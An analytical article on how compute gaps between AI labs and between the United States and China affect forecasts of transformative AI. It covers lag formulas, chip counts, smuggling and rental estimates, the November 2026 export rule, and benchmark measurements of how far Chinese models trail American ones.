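# Compute gaps between AI labs and countries, and the timing of transformative AI in forecasts

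## What a compute gap is and how it could change a forecast date

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or in the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip, that would supply the same power. A compute gap is the ratio between the compute that two developers or two countries have at the same time. In 2025, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI.

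Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, treat compute as a main driver of progress. A tenfold gap in compute could therefore move their dates a good deal, depending on what the compute is used for and which date the forecast is about.

Research takes up compute in three ways. Experiments are the largest use at AI labs. For example, to test whether cleaner text helps, a team might train one small model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, then compare them. Automated researchers are copies of an existing model that write code, launch tests and read the results, and each copy occupies chips while it works. Training runs are the long computations that produce the next model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Serving customers also takes chips but does little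 for the next model, so a company's total compute can be a misleading measure of what it has for research. Google owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's supply, while OpenAI rented about 1.7 million. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) leaves open whether OpenAI or Google's own lab, DeepMind, had more compute to work with, because cloud customers and other Google products use more than half of Google's chips.

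Software efficiency is the capability gained per unit of training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests. Forecasters call the growth of software efficiency "algorithmic progress", although better training data may account for much of it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and many forecasts use it as their measure of capability. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ operations with this year's methods has the same effective compute as a run of 4 × 10²⁶ with last year's.

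### What "timing" can mean

Timing can mean the date when the leading developer reaches a milestone, the number of months before a follower reaches the same level, or the length of takeoff. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability.

Suppose the leader automates AI research in January 2031 and a follower does so that November. If the follower had three times as many chips, it might do so in June instead, but the leader's date would still be January. How much the ten-month gap matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts three years, the two developers go through most of it at the same time. If it lasts six months, the leader has AI far beyond human ability before the follower has automated its research.

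The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives one distribution for when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff, and another for the time from then to superintelligence. Forecasts do not always separate these two estimates.

A gap could affect these quantities through the leader's own compute, the follower's disadvantage, mergers that pool compute, and the pace the leader chooses.

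### The leader's own compute

The date when transformative AI first arrives depends mainly on the best-equipped developer. When the AI Futures Project lowered its projections of how fast the leading project's compute and workforce would grow, its forecast date for superhuman coding became about a year later.

More compute may help the leader both in the training run and in the search for better methods. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suggests that compute helps the search because some methods work only at large scale and because finding out which ones work takes experiments. The essay also notes that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields, which would be a strange coincidence if better algorithms did not depend on computing power. Its conclusion is tentative.

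The leader can also gain compute without the world gaining any. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose. One lab can also rent compute from another, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its rival xAI. A gap that widens in this way can bring the first date forward even if the world total grows as before.

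A leading company cannot expand its compute faster than the industry for long. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world triples its own. Within five years they hold about 80%. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the industry's, if at all, and the first date depends on how many chips the world can make and pay for.

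### The follower's lag

Take two developers whose effective compute grows at the same rate, with the follower always behind by the same ratio. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has multiplied its effective compute by the size of the gap. That gives

**lag = ln(gap) / growth rate of effective compute**

where ln is the natural logarithm and the growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

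If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and nothing else improves, a tenfold gap is a lag of ln(10) / ln(4.5), or 2.30 / 1.50, which is 1.53 years, about 18 months. If both developers also share algorithmic progress of a factor of 3.5 a year, the growth rates add, and the lag falls to 2.30 / (1.50 + 1.25), about 10 months. The gap is still tenfold because shared progress doesn't change the ratio between the developers, but the follower needs less time to make up a tenfold difference.

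The lag grows slowly with the gap because it depends on the gap's logarithm. At these rates, a twofold gap causes a three-month lag and a hundredfold gap causes a 20-month lag.

The rates are illustrative, though the one for compute is better supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, but there is less public data on closed models after early 2025. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

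Estimates for software vary widely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred the figure of 3.5 from how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that other measures are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviews the literature, calls the evidence shoddy, and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

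The formula turns these rates into the following lags for a tenfold gap:

| Growth of compute per year | Shared software progress per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | none | 18 months |
| 4.5× | 3.5× | 10 months |
| 5× | 2× | 12 months |
| 5× | 10× | 7 months |
| 5× | 50× | 5 months |
| 2.5× | 10× | 9 months |

The last row shows that the same gap would delay the follower longer if growth in training compute slowed to the pace of chip sales.

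A common rule of thumb implies a longer lag for followers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. That fits the formula only if software improves slowly or followers do not get the improvements promptly. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which is closer to what the faster software estimates imply. This is weak support for those estimates, because the measured lag also depends on several things the formula leaves out.

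A delay in the spread of methods can lengthen the lag. At the illustrative rates, the lag grows from 10 months to 13 if the follower learns everything six months late. Ho points out that even a lab that could copy a rival's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs. In experiments that Epoch AI reviews, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. A follower with smaller runs therefore gains less from such a method than the leader does.

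Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower. Ho's weak guess is that it narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. If it cut the gap by a factor of three, the lag would drop from 10 months to about 5. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. At the rate in its title, a follower could make up a tenfold gap in under seven months without adding any chips. This rate is of little use for forecasting the leader's date, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from and the leader has none.

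The assumption of equal growth rates may be the next to fail. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, judges that Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributes most of the speed-up to AI that helps the researchers. A leader with more and better AI assistants would improve its software faster than a follower. The gap in effective compute would then widen while the gap in chips stayed tenfold, and the follower would no longer trail by a fixed lag.

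### Merging projects

If two leading labs with equal compute pooled their chips, they could double the compute behind a training run without building a data center. At the illustrative rates, this would give them a head start of ln(2) / 2.76 years, or three months. Four equal labs would gain six months. A leading lab that absorbed a rival a tenth of its size would gain less than two weeks, so a merger matters for the first date only if both partners are large.

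For everyone outside the merger the lag grows by the same three months, although their own arrival dates need not change at all.

The three-month figure leaves out the additional experiments that a merged project could run. It is hard to say how much these would add. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research need not double its speed, because a second team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value. Such duplication could limit what a merged project gains from its additional experiments. But rival labs that keep secrets probably duplicate a good deal of each other's research already, and a merged project could stop doing so.

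### Choosing the pace

The size of a lead may also affect how fast the leader wants to go. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models sooner and with less testing. It calls for measures to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers deliberately slow the improvement of their models. He argued that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On this view, a large gap could make the first date later if the leader chooses to slow down, whereas additional compute makes it earlier if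 the leader uses it to go faster.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much the leader could slow down and still stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. At the illustrative rates, that would shorten the lead by three days. A one-year slowdown that the follower did not join would erase the entire ten-month lead and put the leader behind.

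A lead of 12 to 24 months is also hard to get from chips alone. If software were shared, a 12-month lead would take a compute gap of about 16-fold, and a 24-month lead about 250-fold. Anthropic does not assume shared software, and argues that a compute advantage compounds into an algorithmic one because more compute allows more experiments. With a tenfold gap in chips, a 12-month lead would require the follower's methods to be about four months out of date, which seems plausible. A 24-month lead would require them to be two and a half years out of date, whereas several other labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1, in 2024.

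## The compute gap between the United States and China, measured and projected

The largest American AI developers have about ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones. Pilz and Khan (December 2026), writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimate that the top five American developers average 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese developers average 130,000. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. The Chinese average is about 325,000 H100 equivalents, only slightly more than Colossus 1, the single data center that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI.

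Pilz and Khan give an 80% interval of 6 to 18 for the ratio. At the illustrative rates used earlier, this wide range changes the follower's lag by only about five months, from 8 months with a sixfold gap to 13 with an 18-fold gap. Varying software progress across plausible rates changed the lag more, from 5 months to 12 for a fixed tenfold gap. A good estimate of algorithmic progress would therefore improve forecasts of when China will reach a milestone more than an exact count of Chinese chips would.

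### How the ratio depends on what one counts

Pilz and Khan also estimate the ratio of total American to Chinese compute. They get about 11 to 1 if they count chips by location, and about 8 to 1 if they assign chips to the home country of whoever uses them. The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, Chinese companies would be using nearly 40% more compute than is located in China. American companies use chips abroad too, so the real figure is probably higher.

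Counting compute by user is better for forecasting when a Chinese developer will reach a given level of capability, because a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. Counting it by location shows how much compute China would have left if it lost access to foreign data centers.

Comparing memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. It often limits how fast a trained model can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. China probably does better on this measure in part because of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. The H20 performs about a seventh as many operations per second as the H100 but has slightly more memory bandwidth.

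Arithmetic speed is usually a better measure than bandwidth of a country's capacity for training runs. AI models doing research depend more on bandwidth because they spend their time writing text and code. If they come to do most AI research, China's disadvantage in research could be smaller than the tenfold figure suggests.

Counting chips by owner gives a larger gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, a ratio of about 14 to 1 even without other American owners. But the Chinese figure excludes both smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggling would add about three percentage points to China's share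 and lower the ratio to roughly 9 to 1.

Drawing on customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI's page *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. Pilz and Khan also counted compute by location but found a ratio of 11 to 1. Epoch's ratio may be lower partly because its total includes older chips, from years when China's share was larger. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had forecast a similar share for China, about 12% in mid-2026. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang also uses a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

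Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Both estimates can be true if American compute is divided among more labs. They are harder to reconcile with Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap between the top five companies on each side, though one or two very large companies could raise that average well above the gap between a typical pair. The lag would be about five months with a 3.5-fold gap and ten months with a tenfold one.

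All these ratios describe existing chips. The ratio for newly acquired chips can be very different, and the overall ratio moves toward it over time. IFP calculated that if the US government banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year. If the government allowed exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The current ratio of about 10 to 1 falls between these figures because China still gets a good part of its compute from foreign chips.

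### Where Chinese compute comes from

China has bought many of its chips legally. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers probably bought around 198,000 Nvidia A100s in the two years before the first broad American controls of October 2022. That is about 62,000 H100 equivalents, which is not much by today's standards. China also imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100 equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and an American ban in April 2025. The United States lifted the ban in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200.

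#### Smuggling

Smuggled chips probably make up about a third of the compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as xAI had at the time. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

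The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each one sells and adds an estimate of the chips that bypass vendors, which gives about 700,000.

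The two methods roughly agree, but each depends on a guess about what reporters and prosecutors have missed. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known chips would mean a total of 3 million if the detection rate were 10% and 375,000 if it were 80%. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the known total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

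Trade statistics can partly check estimates of chip smuggling without relying on detected cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips on that one route.

#### Overseas rental

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them abroad, because American controls restricted where chips went much more than who used them remotely. A Biden administration framework would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025 before its full restrictions took effect. TechSpot reported that year, citing people familiar with the work, that Alibaba and ByteDance ran parts of their large training runs on offshore clusters comparable to those of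 leading American labs. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China.

Some of these arrangements are large. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. The two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, almost twice the average total compute that Pilz and Khan give for a top Chinese developer.

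The practice drew attention in Washington after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

American data centers also run Chinese models, since anyone can download the weights of an open model and serve it from an American cloud. None of the ratios count this as Chinese compute. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. A Chinese developer can then reach customers without having the chips to serve them, so it can keep more of its own compute for research, although it gains no extra chips for training.

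#### Chinese chips

Based on official chip ratings, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, though these ratings may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Huawei's output is still small by international standards, so its lead is due in large part to the fall in legal imports from Nvidia.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. In testimony for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith compared Huawei with all American production. He estimated Huawei's 2026 total at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of the American total of 6.89 million.

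Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, at an older generation of technology. Huawei has published an ambitious plan for better chips, but Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch AI compared the two companies' plans and projects that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

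Huawei cannot easily make up for this with volume, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and an AI chip is of little use without it. China can make more processors than it has HBM for. If Huawei cannot get foreign memory, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

Huawei's showcase data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

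More optimistic accounts of Chinese hardware usually look at individual chips. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found in July 2025 that Chinese hardware had been closing the gap on several measures of processing and data transfer. They noted that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek relied mainly on Nvidia, and they still expected bottlenecks in manufacturing and software to hold China back. The 2026 production estimates support their caution.

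#### Money

Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital, especially for startups, as a cause of the compute shortage alongside export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. That average is about nine times Alibaba's planned annual investment, which is close to the ratio of US to Chinese compute.

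Money explains only part of the gap. A company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them, and one with too few chips earns less from customers. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the gap would vanish if Washington dropped its controls.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

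On November 16, 2026, the United States announced a rule against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to stop overseas data centers from using such chips to provide computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). It took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that advanced chips now need an export license if they are for a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

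The same rule added license requirements for five countries from which chips often reach China, most of them in Southeast Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A week after the announcement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms. These measures affect rental, smuggling and Chinese chip design.

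If the rule ended overseas rental completely, Pilz and Khan's ratio by user would rise from 8 to match their ratio by location, about 11. At the illustrative rates, this would lengthen the follower's lag by only about six weeks. The effect on a company that rents most of its training compute could be much larger. Sources familiar with Moonshot expect much longer waits between its major models, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the industry is also under pressure because American developers are cracking down on distillation.

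There is little direct evidence of the rule's effects so far. Lim writes that in November DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying customers to save scarce computing power. This shows how tight DeepSeek's supply is, but it is weak evidence about the rule because DeepSeek was the developer that had avoided training abroad.

### Projections for 2027 and 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, projects the gap under two American policies. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The Chinese total includes compute rented abroad, so the ratios differ from all of Pilz and Khan's.

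In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach. Chinese companies may rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then narrows. In the second scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop the smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 exports. This doubles the gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. After that, the gap depends mostly on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

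The table sets out the four results, along with the lag that each gap would cause at the illustrative rates:

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lag from the 2030 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows strongly | 7× | 3× | 5 months |
| Transactional | Grows weakly | 7× | 5× | 7 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows strongly | 12× | 5× | 7 months |
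| Strict enforcement | Grows weakly | 12× | 17× | 12 months |

The lags are only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether compute and software will still be growing at these rates in 2030. By these estimates, China would reach a given level of capability about seven months later with a 17-fold gap, the largest in the range, than with a threefold gap, the smallest.

Policy affects the gap much more if Chinese chip production stays weak. Strict enforcement then leaves a gap of 17, compared with 5 under the transactional approach. If production grows strongly, the difference shrinks to 5 versus 3, because Chinese chips replace much of what the controls block. Research on HBM suggests that the weak case is more likely, at least without foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 1% of Nvidia's output by 2028 would be very weak growth.

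Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers gain and lose influence. That would probably leave the 2030 gap within the range, but the note's extremes assume that officials stop smuggling and unregulated rental. If they do not, the seven-to-one figure for 2027 is optimistic for the United States.

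Strict enforcement has a large effect in 2027 in either case, whereas Chinese factories need years to respond. If AI begins to automate most AI research in 2027 or 2028, the gap then will be close to 12 to 1 under strict enforcement, even if China later builds chips very successfully. If this automation begins after 2030, the success of Huawei and its suppliers may affect the gap more than any US decision about rentals.

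### The dispute over export controls

Many of the people who publish figures on the gap also want to keep it large. The Council on Foreign Relations argues from Huawei's low output that China cannot replace the chips it is unable to buy, so Washington should keep its export controls. Feith testified that compute is likely to decide the competition, because frontier AI rewards larger models and more experiments. IFP presented its B30A estimate as a warning about how much American advantage the sales would give away. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers, credits the controls with part of the current lead and wants them tightened.

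Their data may still be sound. Epoch AI, which does not campaign for controls in these publications, gets similar figures for Huawei. The most dramatic ratios warrant caution, however. The 31 to 1 figure, for example, assumes a year with no exports and no smuggling, but China obtained hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100 equivalents in 2025.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a commercial interest in looser controls. He argues that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Dependence does give Washington some leverage, because a country that rents its chips can lose access to them at short notice, as Chinese companies found in November 2026.

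Rhodium's projections can be used to test the self-reliance argument. If Huang is entirely right, and Chinese production grows strongly under strict enforcement and weakly under the transactional approach, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 in both cases. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead before 2030 without reducing its lead in that year. The argument would then have to rest on what happens after 2030, when an independent Chinese chip industry might keep growing, or on the value of Nvidia's lost sales.

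China also seems to want self-reliance in chips regardless of US policy. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed its export again, which is hard to explain if export controls were China's only reason to build chips at home.

Other critics doubt that controls can achieve enough by themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restrictions on chips and hardware will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but not that they can secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation. Supporters of controls could agree with most of this, since a delay may be enough for their purposes if the critical period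 for AI lasts only a few years.

A more damaging objection, published in Lawfare, is that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions. The article also reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The traffic figure partly reflects price, since developers often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. The narrowing gap is stronger evidence. China's share of the world's AI compute fell over much of the same period, so the controls may have limited China's chips without holding back its models. The article suggests that the controls may even have made the American lead shrink faster, though the models could also have converged for other reasons, such as distillation.

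Both sides mostly argue about how export controls affect the follower, but controls could also affect when the leader arrives. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) finds that chip production has become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute. A chip that Nvidia sells to China may therefore be one that an American developer cannot have. The effect on the leader's date would be small. At the illustrative rates, a leading lab that lost 5% of its compute this way would reach a milestone about a week later, and one that lost 20% about a month later.

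## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, measured the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released that April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), did the same for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The Decoder reports figures on hacking tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates, and Dan Wang gave a range in his November essay for Freedom Frequency.

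| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
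| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4 to 6 months |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | Leading labs of the two countries | 6 to 9 months |

Two of the rows compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

### How researchers measure the lag

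CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. CAISI gives every model one number for its ability and every task one number for its difficulty, and assumes that the probability of success is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the results at once. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

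Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last day when the best American model was no better. Small choices in this step have large effects. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI found a lag of four months but a gap of 8 ECI points. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points should take about seven months. The measured lag is shorter because Epoch AI counts back only to when the leading closed model was not significantly better, and noisy scores make similar models hard to tell apart.

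All these estimates measure a backward lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forecast needs the forward lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both improve at the same steady rate. For Kimi K3, scaling01 finds a backward lag of about five months. The forward lag is about twice as long. The trend for Chinese models reaches the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and Moonshot's own, steeper trend reaches it in just under nine. The forward figures are less certain, partly because Anthropic published Mythos Preview's score only on its own version of the index and scaling01 had to convert it, but they are the better guide to how long a follower will take.

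### What the benchmarks may hide

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 96% to 97% on three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, so these contests now leave little room to show a gap. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%.

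CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them because a Chinese model did badly on them. Its choice of subjects still affects the measured gap, because hacking and abstract reasoning are two of the five equally weighted domains, and a Chinese developer may care less about them than about programming or science. On FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning, V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely", though it also warns of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

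Release dates can also understate the gap. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and ordinary customers got a model of the same class only in June. The date of internal access is the relevant one for judging when a developer can use its best model to speed up its own research. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American developers hold theirs back perhaps a month longer because their safety testing is more thorough.

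### DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At rental prices the run would have cost $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what OpenAI used for the original GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first model of this kind, only four months earlier.

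V3's efficiency was roughly in line with general progress in software, although many people took the two models as proof that compute mattered less than they had thought. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out. If software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, matching GPT-4 should have taken a twelfth of its training compute by then. The updated V3 used a sixth and scored 11 ECI points higher. That is a good result, but not an exceptional one if software efficiency grows by more than a factor of 3.5 a year, as several estimates suggest.

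DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. An experimental version of V3.2, released that September, scored 145 with almost the same training compute. DeepSeek had gained about 5 points in eight months from better methods alone, or 8 points a year, while the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. The scores have error margins of several points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a trailing lab can improve quickly without increasing its training compute and still fall further behind.

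### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model of late 2025, but CAISI (2025) placed it behind the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came much closer. It came out on July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and beat both in a test of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking based on users' preferences, and cost 40% less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

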